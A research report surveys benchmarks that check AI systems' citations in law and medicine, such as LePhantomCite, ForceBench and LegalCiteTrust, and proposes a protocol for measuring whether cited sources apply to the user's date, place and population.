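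The researchers tested five models from early 2024 on 1,200 questions, which produced more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. About 30% of the statements from the best system, GPT-4 with RAG, were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

In one error of scope, GPT-4 with RAG recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, in which the current flows one way. Its source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, in which the current flows both ways. The mismatch was visible because the answer and the source named different types of device. If the answer had copied a dose from the source without naming the device, the source would have supported the answer. Someone with a monophasic defibrillator might have set the dose too low, because biphasic devices use lower currents.

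SourceCheckup counts a statement as supported if at least one source in the answer supports it. This is sensible for an answer that lists several sources at the end, but it can hide a conflict between old and new sources. If an answer about the tenant cited both versions of section 574b, "the tenant must object in writing" would pass because of the old version, even though the new one contradicts it.

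*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation that discusses SourceCheckup, separates whether a source is adequate for the user's situation from whether it exists and whether it supports the claim. Adequacy depends on how current the source is, which population it covers and how the study was designed. The paper proposes this distinction but does not test it.

### Letting raters choose a better source

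Xu and colleagues argue that the standard formula overrates some citations because it is calculated only from the passages the system cited. In their example, a sentence about inertia cites the script of a science fiction film. The script supports the sentence, so the citation receives the maximum score, although a physics book would be a better source.

CiteEval showed human raters the question, the whole answer and all the passages the system had retrieved, up to ten per question. Raters could delete a citation as misleading, redundant or "substandard", meaning relevant but less helpful than another source. They could also add a better citation from the retrieved passages. They then rated the original citations for each sentence from 1 to 5. The 1,200 answers came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models, all instructed to cite their sources.

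This design could catch the outdated section 574b only if the search returned both versions, because raters could not look for sources elsewhere. The rater would also have to work out which version applied. The guidelines call for helpful and credible sources but do not mention dates or jurisdictions, and the raters were data professionals, not lawyers.

Only 1.3% of the raters' decisions about citations were to delete one as substandard. This figure is weak evidence about law or medicine, since the questions came from general collections of web and encyclopedia queries, for which an outdated source is often harmless.

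Xu and colleagues also built an automatic version with GPT-4o. Its scores for individual sentences had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for older metrics, so it is clearly better at predicting these raters' judgments. But the raters weren't told to look for superseded laws, so agreement with them doesn't show that it can detect one. Xu and colleagues suggest that future versions could take the user's location into account, which would help with sources from the wrong country.

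### Automatic checking of legal citations

To check a citation in a court filing, the checker has to find the cited case before comparing the two texts. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) introduces LePhantomCite, a benchmark for this task with 1,300 short texts containing 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which have errors.

A thousand of the texts are excerpts from US appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had today's chatbots. The researchers altered citations in half of them. The other 300 texts are language models' statements of what a case decided, which the researchers checked by hand against Westlaw.

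They then had AI agents look for the errors using web search and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The table shows the share of errors that two of the agents found in the 390 texts set aside for testing.

| Type of error | Number in the full benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | 158 | 100% | 94% |
| The case name and the reference belong to different cases | 189 | 100% | 84% |
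| The page number is wrong | 177 | 53% | 4% |
| The quotation has altered words | 167 | 95% | 72% |
| The case does not support the stated rule | 416 | 83% | 66% |

GPT-5 found 84% of the errors overall, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Code found 63%, and about 76% of its flags were correct. The blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that the first two types of error need only a database lookup, while the other three require the text of the opinion. Page numbers were hardest, partly because free databases often lack the official page breaks.

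None of the five types covers a real case, accurately described, that a later court has overruled. An agent that flagged such a case would lose points, because the benchmark treats nearly every citation the researchers left unaltered as correct. This is fair if the court overruled the case after the lawyer filed the brief, since the right standard is the law at the time of filing. But the benchmark would also count the citation as correct if the court had already overruled the case by then.

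The agents would have had trouble checking this anyway. Liu and colleagues note that free collections such as CourtListener do not record whether a precedent is still good law. Citators do, but most are part of commercial services. Without one, an agent would have to find the later decision and recognize that it overruled the earlier one. In 2025, GPT-5 often failed to recognize the overruling even when it had the later decision's full text.

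Lawyers sometimes record a case's status in the citation itself. One excerpt cites *Fletcher v. District of Columbia* with a note that the court later vacated the judgment on other grounds. The researchers altered the page number and the rule but left the note alone. Deleting such notes would be an easy way to add a sixth type of error.

The same omission affects the paper's estimate of how often chatbots get citations wrong. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight ChatGPT models released between 2023 and 2025 and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1's error rate was 6.6%, compared with 1.2% for the best GPT-4o version from 2024. These rates include only cases that did not exist or had the wrong name, so a brief that cited *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law on abortion would not have counted as an error.

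### ForceBench: when a claim is stronger than its source

A support check can also fail when the passage does state its limits. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Relevant Is Not Warranted* with a benchmark called ForceBench. Each of its 198 items has a passage, a claim the passage supports, and a slightly stronger version of the claim that goes beyond the passage. A good checker should give the supported claim a higher score.

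The researchers strengthened the claims in five ways:

| What changes | Pairs | Supported claim | Strengthened claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 40 | Taking sodium valproate in pregnancy is associated with a risk to the child of up to 40%. | Taking it results in that risk. |
| Certainty | 39 | Some evidence suggests men may have been more susceptible to a 14th-century plague. | Men were more susceptible. |
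| Scope | 40 | In a trial, one drug was no better than another for prolonged seizures in children. | It was no better for patients with such seizures. |
| Time | 39 | New Jersey had nine casinos as of 2019. | There are nine casinos now. |
| Numbers | 40 | Each Ebola patient typically infects about 1.5 to 2 others. | Each patient infects 2 others. |

The material came from existing collections of answers with citations. Two research assistants independently reviewed 433 candidate pairs, agreeing on which to accept or reject with a kappa of 0.78. The researchers then settled disagreements, removed pairs that changed more than one thing and limited the number of each type. They had looked for passages with clear limits, so the results don't show how common such overstatements are in ordinary answers.

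The main measure is the *monotonicity violation rate*,

$$\text{MVR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[s_i^{\text{raised}} \ge s_i^{\text{safe}}\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $s_i^{\text{safe}}$ is the checker's score for the supported claim and $s_i^{\text{raised}}$ is its score for the stronger one. The checker commits a violation whenever the stronger claim scores at least as high. For example, if it labels both casino claims "fully supported", they both score 1 and the pair counts as a violation.

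In a test on 17 May 2026, four model judges (Qwen 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) each received the question, the passage and one claim at a time. When they were asked whether the passage supported the claim, as in an ordinary prompt, they committed violations in 374 of 792 comparisons (47.2%). When they were asked whether the claim was stronger than the passage warranted, the rate fell to 24.5% (194 of 792).

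The stricter prompt named the five kinds of overstatement, which might have given the judges an unfair hint. The researchers therefore tried another prompt that named none of them and asked whether the passage justified the claim exactly as worded. The rate was again 24.5%. With a prompt that added irrelevant criteria, such as fluency and the placement of the citation, the rate was 50.9%. The improvement seems to come from asking about the strength of the claim, not from a longer list of instructions.

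Rejecting both claims in a pair also counts as a violation, so the violation rate is not the share of overstated claims that a judge accepts. Under the stricter prompt, each claim could score only 1 or 0. Supported claims scored 0.754 higher on average than overstated ones, and the judges ranked 75.5% of pairs correctly. Because these figures are so close, the judges can have reversed the order in only about one comparison. Nearly all the violations were therefore ties or unusable replies, and the ties could include pairs in which the judge was too strict and rejected both claims.

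Ties may also explain why a simple program that counted the words shared by claim and passage had a violation rate of 32.8%, well below the judges' rate under the ordinary prompt. The program's scores can take many values, so two claims rarely tie, while the judges had only three possible scores. The lower rate does not mean that counting words is a better way to check a citation.

### Which kinds of overstatement are hardest to catch?

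With the ordinary prompt, the judges did best on changes in relation, which often show in a word or two. They had more trouble with changes in certainty, numbers and time. Wang and colleagues suggest that detecting these requires attention to hedges, ranges and dates, while the people and things in the two claims stay the same.

The researchers also wrote a program to look for missing qualifiers, such as a "may" that became "will" or a date that disappeared, and it too often failed on time. Its violation rate was 23.2% overall, but 43.6% on time and 35.0% on numbers. These figures imply that it failed on only 15 of the other 119 pairs, or about 13%. The researchers designed it around the same five categories, so it would probably do worse on new material.

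The scope and time pairs resemble errors in real answers. A summary that turns a trial in children into a finding about all patients drops a limit, just as the dulaglutide summary dropped the 26 weeks. Changing the checker's prompt can help when the passage states the limit. Wang and colleagues also include jurisdictions among the limits that a claim can drop, so a passage that describes a rule as Californian should not count as support for a claim about the whole United States.

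### When the passage does not state its limits

ForceBench does not test whether a source is still current or has authority. Wang and colleagues excluded both because a single passage is not enough to judge either. Their time pairs work because the passage about casinos says "As of 2019". The old section 574b has no such phrase, so the claim that a tenant must object in writing is no stronger than the text, and a judge using the stricter prompt should pass the claim.

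The judges also had instructions to use only the cited passage, so they would have had to ignore any knowledge of the 2025 amendment. This rule makes sense for testing whether a passage supports a claim, and dropping it would make the check depend on the judge's memory. In tests on Chinese law, models usually chose the newer law when the older one governed. A judge with the same bias might accept a current provision for an old case and reject the correct older one.

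Giving the judge more of the cited document helps only if the limit appears in that document. Lexis+ AI cited two cases for overruled rules, and the extra text would help with *People v. Lopez* but not with *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*.

The missing information has to come from outside the passage. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating language models, has a separate check for whether the documents were current on the date of the decision. Someone has to supply the right date, which the check uses with a versioned snapshot of the document collection. It can return "unknown" instead of a score.

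## Which evaluations already score applicability separately?

Several evaluations from 2026 score applicability, or come close to it, but the term doesn't always mean scope. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines a citation as applicable if the source supports the claim it is attached to, which this report calls support. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a source as applicable if it suits the jurisdiction, the type of tenancy and the legal issue. This matches scope, except that the definition does not mention dates.

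The outdated section 574b could pass both tests, because it supports the bad advice to the tenant and is German law about ending a residential lease. An Austrian provision with the same wording would pass Li and colleagues' test but fail the tenancy study's test.

### Existence, fidelity and applicability

LegalCiteTrust, from July 2026, has 72 research tasks in Chinese law. Each asks for a long report on a main question and several subtopics, with citations to laws and cases. The evaluation gives every citation three scores from 0 to 1:

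- Existence: can the checker find the law and article, or the case?
- Fidelity: does the report describe the source accurately?
- Applicability: does the source support the claim?

A report's Trust score is the average product of the three,

$$s_{\text{trust}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E_i F_i A_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of citations that count. An accurately described article that supports only part of the claim scores $1 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. A claim that stretches its source, the error that ForceBench tests, also gets 0.5 for applicability.

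Software looks up the laws in a database, and a model judge scores fidelity and applicability. The judge's applicability labels agreed well with a legal expert's (kappa 0.80 for laws and 0.92 for cases). But the expert applied the same definition, so this agreement is weak evidence that the judge would detect a source from the wrong time or place.

### Does the scoring penalize repealed law?

The evaluation by Li and colleagues includes whether a law is in force in its existence score. A law that the database lists as effective gets 1, and a law that has expired or is not yet in force gets 0.5. Li and colleagues do not describe checking whether the law was in force on the date of the facts.

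This can hide the use of outdated law, as their example of an applicability error shows. An AI-written report claimed that the ordinary right to revoke a gift does not cover a promise of real estate in a divorce agreement. It cited Article 186 of China's Contract Law, which says that a donor can generally revoke a gift before transferring the property. The article doesn't support the claim and, if anything, suggests the opposite. The discussion calls the rule real but doesn't mention that the Civil Code replaced the Contract Law in 2021.

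Suppose the report had cited Article 186 only for the general rule. Fidelity and applicability would both be 1, and existence would be 0.5 if the database listed the law as expired. The product would be 0.5, the same as for a current law applied too broadly, so readers couldn't tell from the product alone which error occurred.

The half mark may also be undeserved, because the example does not say when the couple made the agreement, and the old law may have governed it. A report that correctly applied the Contract Law to a gift from 2018 could lose half the credit for that citation, while one that wrongly applied the Civil Code could keep all of it. A judge might still catch the wrong use of the Civil Code under fidelity or applicability, since Li and colleagues say that both can involve statute versions, but they publish no rule for catching it.

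The separate existence scores don't show how common repealed law is either. Qwen_DR, a system that researches in several steps, cited laws 1,223 times with an average existence score of 0.919. It therefore lost about 99 points, which could come from 99 citations that the checker could not resolve, 198 citations of expired or pending law, or a mixture.

The Trust score can miss two other kinds of scope error. Foreign laws and drafts don't count toward it, so a report could present a bill as law without lowering its score. For cases, the existence score records only whether the checker found the decision, not whether a later court overturned it.

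Leaving sources out can also raise the Trust score, because a report with no countable citations gets a 1. Farui, a commercial legal system, had the highest average Trust score (0.91), although its individual law citations had the lowest existence score of the seven systems (0.66). Farui covered less than 40% of the required content.

### What happened when the system could search for cases

Li and colleagues also gave one model, Qwen3.6 Plus, progressively more search tools. In this comparison, they use "Support" to mean the amount of legal authority in a report, whether or not the report uses it correctly.

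| Search tools | Case citations in 72 reports | Support | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Laws | 2 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Laws and cases | 146 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Laws, cases and the web | 73 | 0.42 | 0.74 |

Adding case search to law search raised Support by 0.14 and lowered Trust by 0.05. The scores for law citations barely changed, so the drop in Trust seems to come from the new case citations, which averaged between 0.80 and 0.83 on each component. The checker could not match 29 of the 146 cases. Some of those may be real decisions missing from its databases, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge. The uncertainty ranges for the two Trust scores overlap slightly.

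This is a useful warning that more citations create more chances for error. The evaluation did not count out-of-scope sources, so it doesn't show whether case search led the model to more of them.

The researchers also had a model revise the reports written with law and case search. When the feedback identified only the citations the checker could not find, Trust rose from 0.74 to 0.81. When the feedback covered all three components, Trust reached 0.89. The same evaluation method supplied the feedback and scored the revisions, so these gains are probably larger than an independent check would show.

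### Tenancy questions in New South Wales

The tenancy study, from November 2026, comes closer to measuring scope. Liang and colleagues wrote 2,000 questions about renting a home in New South Wales and held out 300 for the final test. All the answers came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, which received retrieved documents and cited them. Two legal experts labeled the answers.

The study separates three properties of a cited source: whether a reader can trace it, whether it applies, and whether it supports the claim. It also lists seven serious failures, any one of which disqualifies a response. These include using the wrong jurisdiction or tenancy context, inventing a citation, and answering when the system should have asked a question or declined.

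A response $i$ counts as trustworthy if

$$\tau_i = (1-h_i)\prod_{k \in \mathcal{R}_i} z_i^{(k)} = 1,$$

where $h_i$ is 1 if the response contains any serious failure, and each $z_i^{(k)}$ is 1 if the response meets a required standard. The standards cover legal correctness, evidence and the decision whether to answer. The set $\mathcal{R}_i$ contains the ones that the question calls for, so a response that rightly declines does not also need to state the law.

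The researchers then added four safeguards, one at a time:

| Configuration | Accurate answers | Trustworthy responses | Serious failures | Claims supported by their citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic retrieval | 82.3% | 58.7% | 20.7% | 70.2% |
| + checks on jurisdiction, tenancy type and topic | 83.0% | 65.7% | 15.7% | 77.8% |
| + selecting evidence before writing | 83.7% | 72.0% | 11.7% | 84.5% |
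| + checking claims against citations | 83.7% | 78.0% | 8.0% | 91.2% |
| + choosing whether to answer, ask, decline or refer | 84.0% | 82.3% | 5.7% | 92.0% |

From the first configuration to the last, accuracy rose by less than two points, while trustworthy responses rose by almost 24 points and serious failures fell by 15. With basic retrieval, at least 71 of the 300 responses reached the expected answer but were not trustworthy. Someone who measured only accuracy would have seen little reason to add any of the safeguards.

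The second row matters most for scope. At this step, the researchers added a check that each document suited the jurisdiction, the kind of tenancy and the topic before the system selected evidence. Out of 300 responses, accurate answers rose from 247 to 249, trustworthy ones from 176 to 197, and those with a serious failure fell from 62 to 47. This step accounts for a third of the total reduction in serious failures, although its share might differ if the safeguards had been added in another order. The researchers report significance tests only for the first configuration against the last.

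### Is wrong-context evidence reported separately?

The study doesn't report applicability separately. The experts looked for evidence from the wrong jurisdiction or tenancy context, but the study publishes only a combined rate for all seven types of failure. The 15 fewer failures could therefore include fewer invented deadlines or dangerous omissions as well as fewer sources from the wrong context. The share of supported claims doesn't show whether the sources apply to the user's situation, because it measures only whether they support the claims. Publishing the count for each type of failure would fill much of this gap, presumably without new labeling.

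The design also made some scope errors unlikely. The document collection covered only New South Wales residential tenancies, so the search could not return a law from Victoria, though the model could still recall one from training. Most of the improvement in the second row probably came from matching the tenancy type and the topic. The collection was also fixed at one date, and the definition of applicability did not include dates, so an old wording of a New South Wales rule would count as applicable. Experts could still have marked the resulting answer as legally incorrect.

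The study reports how often the system chose correctly between answering, asking for more information, declining and referring the user elsewhere, which partly covers whether it warns the user that a source may not fit. This rate rose from 69.0% to 88.7% with the last safeguard. Asking for a missing date would count toward it, but so would asking for any other decisive fact.

### Medical evaluations

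The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a model that reviews other systems' medical answers for risks. In one example, a clear error of scope, an answer recommended a statin to a patient with an LDL cholesterol of 195 mg/dL and cited guidance from the US Preventive Services Task Force. That guidance excludes people with levels above 190. The report notes that the patient may still need a statin, but that the reason given is wrong.

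The developers also tested how models use evidence on 1,706 medical questions. The models could search a fixed knowledge base before giving a verdict, and three other language models judged the results. The judges had to decide two things:

- Consistency: did the response represent the evidence faithfully and reason from it without contradiction?
- Support: was the evidence sufficient for the conclusion?

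The consistency criteria include some of what a scope measure needs. Judges had to check whether a response preserved the people, conditions and degree of certainty in its source. They could also accept a response as consistent if it set a study aside because the population or conditions were different. In one case, two models found the same abstract about the drug crisantaspase. The drug alone slowed the growth of transplanted tumors, but it stopped the growth only when combined with another compound. The untrained model accepted the claim that the drug alone stops the growth, while the trained model rejected it.

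The main score is the share of all responses that were both consistent and supported. With GLM-5.2 as the judge, specialized training raised it from 13.8% to 67.8% for a small model and from 49.0% to 74.9% for the largest. Part of the improvement comes from searching more, because a response with no retrieved evidence could not pass. On one of the two question sets, the small model ran searches on only 39 of 706 questions before training and on all of them afterward.

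The report does not give the number of failures that involved the wrong patients or conditions. A misquotation and a study applied to the wrong population both count as inconsistent. The judges could also use only the supplied text, so they could catch the statin error if the text included the 190 limit. They could not tell that a guideline had been replaced unless this was in one of the retrieved documents.

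*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed definition of applicability. Its "contextual applicability" covers the patient's age and condition, the test and its units, the country and region, and the version of the document. Physicians used these criteria to confirm that each guideline behind the answer key fitted the case, but nobody used them to score the models' sources.

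The models get a score for "evidence application", which combines judging whether evidence fits the patient with using it to reach a conclusion. On 365 cases built from real laboratory reports, ten systems averaged 0.37 out of 1, with OpenEvidence the highest at 0.70. A model could lose these points by choosing a guideline meant for different patients or by misusing the right one. Physicians also agreed least about the grading of this stage, with kappas of 0.48 to 0.69.

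Models earned points for naming a source at a separate stage, "evidence matching", where the average was 0.17. The prompts never asked for sources, so this low score partly measures whether models volunteer them. Zhao and colleagues note that responses relying on equivalent international guidance may also have missed credit, because the answer key is based mainly on Chinese guidelines. A measure of scope would need to distinguish foreign guidance that conflicts with the local rule from guidance that agrees with it.

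The same systems each answered at least 311 of 319 multiple-choice questions correctly. The wrong options included outdated recommendations and advice meant for other patients. But the questions included the guideline's name, so the systems did not have to work out which guideline applied.

### Scores for the date alone

Evaluations of statutes come closest to scoring scope separately, because a database can record when each version was in force. The German study by Prior and colleagues includes a mark for the statute's version, and the TALD score for Chinese cases gives credit only for the version the court applied.

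The French tax benchmark, *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, has a provenance score that measures whether the texts a system retrieved include the version in force on the relevant date. A system that searched only current law scored 0%, which was almost inevitable because the researchers had kept questions whose answers no longer appear in the current text. The score also covers only retrieval. One of the systems fetched up to five texts, and the score does not show which of them the model relied on.

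The French researchers score answers by matching article numbers and figures instead of using a model judge, which might have the same bias toward current law as the models being tested. Matching works only for questions with an exact answer.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, gives a formula that would score dates for individual citations:

$$CQ = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} CP(c)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\left[CR(c)+CT(c)\right].$$

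Here $C$ is the set of statutes a response cites. $CP$ is 1 if the cited article exists, $CR$ is 1 if courts have cited it in similar cases, and $CT$ is 1 if it was in force on the relevant date. The study measured only existence. Ovcharov says this line of work has never put the other two components into practice and argues that they are the ones that could distinguish good systems from bad.

The existence results support that argument. Ovcharov checked 400 answers about Ukrainian law from four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, against a database of citations in court decisions. With a small version of the database, 15% to 21% of the models' citations appeared not to exist. With a much larger version, about 1% or less of the citations in the same answers appeared not to exist, and the four models were too close to rank. Four articles were still missing, and Ovcharov could not tell whether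 one of them had been repealed.

Even with all three components, the formula would not detect the tenant's problem. The study identifies a citation by code and article number. Section 574b was in force both before and after January 2025, so $CT$ would be 1 whichever wording the answer relied on. The score would have to identify the version as well as the article to detect the error. The Thai benchmark by Akarajaradwong and colleagues already has the dated wordings needed for this.

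De Martim argues that a legal benchmark should specify the date, the jurisdiction and the accepted authorities in advance. The evaluations above each score only some of these:

| Evaluation | What it scores | Where scope comes in | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Existence, fidelity and support for the claim | Expired or pending law gets half marks for existence | The date of the facts, overruled cases, and foreign or draft law |
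| Liang and colleagues | Accuracy, supported claims, serious failures and the decision to answer | Wrong jurisdiction or tenancy context is one of seven serious failures | A separate rate for wrong-context evidence, and dates |
| *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* | Consistent and supported use of evidence, and traceable sources | Judges check whether a response respects the population and conditions in its evidence | A separate rate for scope errors, and whether guidance is current |
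| Zhao and colleagues | Stages of clinical reasoning | Judging whether evidence fits the patient is part of "evidence application" | A separate rate for evidence that does not fit |
| Prior and colleagues | Outcome, reasoning, legal basis and version | The version mark | Citations as such, and jurisdiction |
| Huang and colleagues | Overlap with the provisions that the court applied | Only the court's version earns credit | The answer to the dispute, and jurisdiction |
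| *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* | Article, figure and retrieved version | The provenance score | Which retrieved version the answer used, and jurisdiction |
| Ovcharov | Existence | The formula includes relevance and validity on a date | Any measurement of either |

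## How could scope-faithfulness be measured separately from citation accuracy?

To check whether a source applies to a user's case, an auditor needs the relevant facts about the user and a record of when, where and to whom the source applies.

Few evaluations measure both citation accuracy and scope-faithfulness. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks and found that 44 cite statutes in at least some of their reference answers, but only nine fully identify the version. They also say that none grades a model on the version, which is slightly too strong because Huang and colleagues' score gives credit only for the version the court applied.

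The protocol below has five steps. Most have published precedents, but none of the evaluations described so far combines them. The parts marked as new are untested proposals.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Fix the governing date, place and population for each question | Published. One medical benchmark fixes all three, while legal ones usually fix the date or the place |
| Record each source's validity using evidence from outside the source | Published for statutes, technical standards and retracted papers |
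| Score existence, support and scope, in that order | The three judgments are published, but a separate scope rate among supported citations is new |
| Set aside out-of-scope sources that the answer labels as such | Published as a proposal for retracted papers, new for other sources |
| Ask paired questions that differ only in date or place | Published for answers, new for citations |

### Fixing the facts of the question

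For the German tenant, the entries would be 20 February 2025, Germany, and a tenant renting a flat from a landlord who had no grounds for immediate termination. The last entry matters because such grounds would rule out an objection. Whoever writes the question should also record why that date applies.

Two published methods establish which version of a law governs a case. Huang and colleagues take the version from the court's own citations. This accounts for exceptions to the rule against retroactivity, but it works only where a court has already ruled. Prior and colleagues start from an amendment that makes a substantive change, such as to a right, a deadline or an amount, and have a language model write a case based on the difference. This method can cover very recent amendments, but lawyers have to review the cases.

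### Recording when a source holds

The auditor next records the dates, territory and people to which each cited source applies. This information comes from official gazettes for statutes, citators for court decisions, publishers' registers for guidelines, and Crossref or Retraction Watch for papers. The old wording of section 574b would have the entry "Germany, residential tenancies, until 31 December 2024".

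The record also needs a value for "unknown". When Akarajaradwong and colleagues count invented citations, they leave out those they can't check against their database, such as citations to ministerial regulations. An auditor can likewise leave out citations whose validity is unknown and publish how many there are. Checking part of the record against a second source also helps. Feng did this for 102 Medicaid limits and found one disagreement.

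A source can govern a case even if its date looks wrong. For example, the German rules on hospital treatment volumes list the thresholds for each year. Bae found that, for years when a threshold changed, programs built from the current text scored the same as programs built from the text of the right date. This is weak evidence about retrieval, because the model that wrote the programs seems to have been able to supply the thresholds without the text. The auditor should therefore check whether the cited text contains the governing rule, not whether it is the version from the right year.

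### Scoring the citations

The auditor then scores each citation in three steps:

1. Find the source. If it doesn't exist, stop.
2. Compare the claim as written with the cited passage, ignoring the user's case. If the passage doesn't support the claim, stop.
3. Compare the source's entry in the record with the facts fixed for the question.

The order of the steps determines where to count an error that fits two headings. The dulaglutide abstract gave the length of the trial and the summary left it out, so that error counts at step 2. The old section 574b states no expiry date, so the tenant's error counts at step 3. Because errors like the first count as support failures, the scope rate will miss many overstated findings. The auditor can still track these by sorting support failures by type, for example with the five types of overstatement that Wang and colleagues use.

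An answer may cite an out-of-scope source if it labels it as such. The auditor leaves these citations out of the calculation and reports their number separately, because a system could otherwise raise its score by adding historical notes. The label must state the relevant limit, such as "until 31 December 2024", and the answer's conclusion must not depend on the source. "This wording applied until the end of 2024, so your email of February 2025 is invalid" is correctly labelled but fails because its conclusion relies on the expired wording. When no source governs the question, however, an answer can rely on a foreign decision or a study of other patients if it explains that nothing closer exists.

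The auditor should also list the uncited statements of law or medical advice, such as those in answers from Westlaw's tool, check them against the governing rule, and report them as a separate count.

### A worked example

The figures in this audit are invented. After setting aside the labeled sources, the auditor has 200 citations.

| Check | Citations that pass | Share of those that passed the previous check | Share of all 200 |
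|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | 190 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| It supports the claim | 171 | 90.0% | 85.5% |
| It is in scope | 137 | 80.1% | 68.5% |

Citation accuracy is 85.5%. Scope-faithfulness given support is

$$\frac{\sum_i E_i P_i S_i}{\sum_i E_i P_i} = \frac{137}{171} \approx 80.1\%,$$

where $E_i$, $P_i$ and $S_i$ are 1 if citation $i$ passes the check for existence, support and scope, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary citation check would have passed all 171 citations, though one in five of them doesn't govern the user's case.

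The 95% interval for the scope rate is about 74% to 85%, using the Wilson method that Liang and colleagues use for their rates. This assumes the citations are independent, but an answer that gets the date wrong will probably get it wrong in several citations. If answers average $m$ supported citations whose scope scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of roughly $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With four citations per answer and a correlation of one third, the factor is 2 and the interval widens to about 70% to 87%. In a real audit, resampling whole questions would be a better way to calculate the interval.

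The share that passes all three checks, 68.5%, is the most useful single figure for a user. It resembles the tenancy study's rule that any serious failure disqualifies a response. But it can't show whether a system has become better at handling scope. If the developer eliminated invented citations and nothing else changed, about 180 citations would have support and 144 of those would also be in scope. The overall figure would rise to 72%, but the scope rate would stay at 80% because the system's handling of scope hadn't improved.

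### When the scope rate misleads

The scope rate can mislead when two systems find support for different kinds of claims. Suppose half of the 200 citations concern law that has never changed and half concern amended law. System A is the one from the audit above, and system B, also invented, rarely finds a supporting source for amended law.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged law: supported citations | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
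| Unchanged law: supported and in scope | 86 (96% of supported) | 86 (96% of supported) |
| Amended law: supported citations | 81 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Amended law: supported and in scope | 51 (63% of supported) | 12 (60% of supported) |
| Scope rate given support, both halves | 80% | 89% |
| Pass all three checks | 68.5% | 49% |

System B's scope rate is nine points higher than System A's, although B does no better on unchanged law and slightly worse on amended law. Its rate is higher only because the support check excluded most of its hard citations.

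An auditor can prevent this by publishing the scope rate alongside citation accuracy and the overall figure, and by breaking down all three by whether the law changed. Alternatively, the auditor can score scope for every cited source that exists, including those that don't support the claims they are cited for. This takes little extra work because the record already lists when and where each source applies.

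### Questions that differ only in date or place

A system can get a good scope rate without using the user's date. If most test questions concern current law, a system that always cites the newest version will usually be right. Balancing the test set between current and past law helps only partly, because that system would still get half the questions right.

Scope-faithfulness can be measured with pairs of questions that have the same facts except for one date. A system earns credit only if it answers both questions correctly, so one that always cites the newest version gets one question right in every pair but earns no credit. If a system is right on a share $a$ of the earlier questions and $b$ of the later ones, its pair score (the share of pairs it gets fully right) lies between $\max(0, a+b-1)$ and $\min(a,b)$. A system that scores 75% on both the earlier and the later questions could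 have a pair score anywhere from 50% to 75%, so the pair score adds information beyond the two averages.

The tenant's question could be asked twice, with the email sent in November 2024 in one version and in February 2025 in the other. To vary the place instead, the question could come from an employee in Vienna or Munich who received notice of dismissal 18 days ago and wants to challenge it in court. Under the usual deadlines, only the employee in Munich still has time.

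The main precedent is *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021), a set of general knowledge questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks them. For instance, the answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1996 in Nigeria and 1959 in the United States. Zhang and Choi scored each response twice, once against the answer for the stated date or place, and once against the answers for all the dates or places they had collected.

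| Retrieval system, 2021 | Right for the stated context | Right for any collected context |
|---|---|---|
| Place left out of the question | 6.1% | 22.6% |
| Place stated in the question | 25.0% | 30.7% |
| Date stated in the question | 18.6% | 26.4% |

Even when the question named a place, about a fifth of the answers that were correct for some place were correct only for a different one. For dates, the share was about 30%. These calculations resemble the scope rate because they also include only answers that would be correct in some setting. The systems are now very old and gave no citations, so the method is more useful today than the percentages.

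It also helps to include pairs in which the answer should stay the same, because a test made up entirely of changed laws would reward a system that changes its answer whenever the date changes. When Zhang and Choi added a date to questions whose answers don't change over time, the retrieval system's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 28.8%.

The Thai benchmark could supply material for new pairs. Akarajaradwong and colleagues have released 498 cases with the cited sections as worded at the time of the decision and as worded today. In a 2014 case, a woman claimed her dead sister's old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund. She lost because the law did not include siblings among the heirs. It now includes them if no closer relatives exist, so the same claim might succeed today. A lawyer would have to write the answer under the current law, since the court ruled only under the old one.

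The two halves of a pair should go to the system in separate conversations. Both should also be in the same part of the dataset, so that developers can't tune a system on one and test it on the other. Liang and colleagues keep families of related questions together for this reason.

### Judging fit in medicine

A statute usually either governs a case or doesn't, but a medical trial can fit a patient to varying degrees. GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, already has a method for judging this fit, and its term for a poor fit is *indirectness*. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines indirectness as a mismatch between the question and the best available evidence in one of four elements: the patients, the treatment, what it is compared with, or the outcome.

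When deciding whether to lower the rating for a mismatch, the reviewer considers how likely it is that the treatment's effect would differ substantially. If there is no reason to expect different relative effects in men and women, a trial mostly in men can inform the treatment of women. Differences in the outcome measured are more serious, because a drug that improves bone density may not prevent fractures. Depending on the mismatch, the reviewer lowers the certainty by one or two levels.

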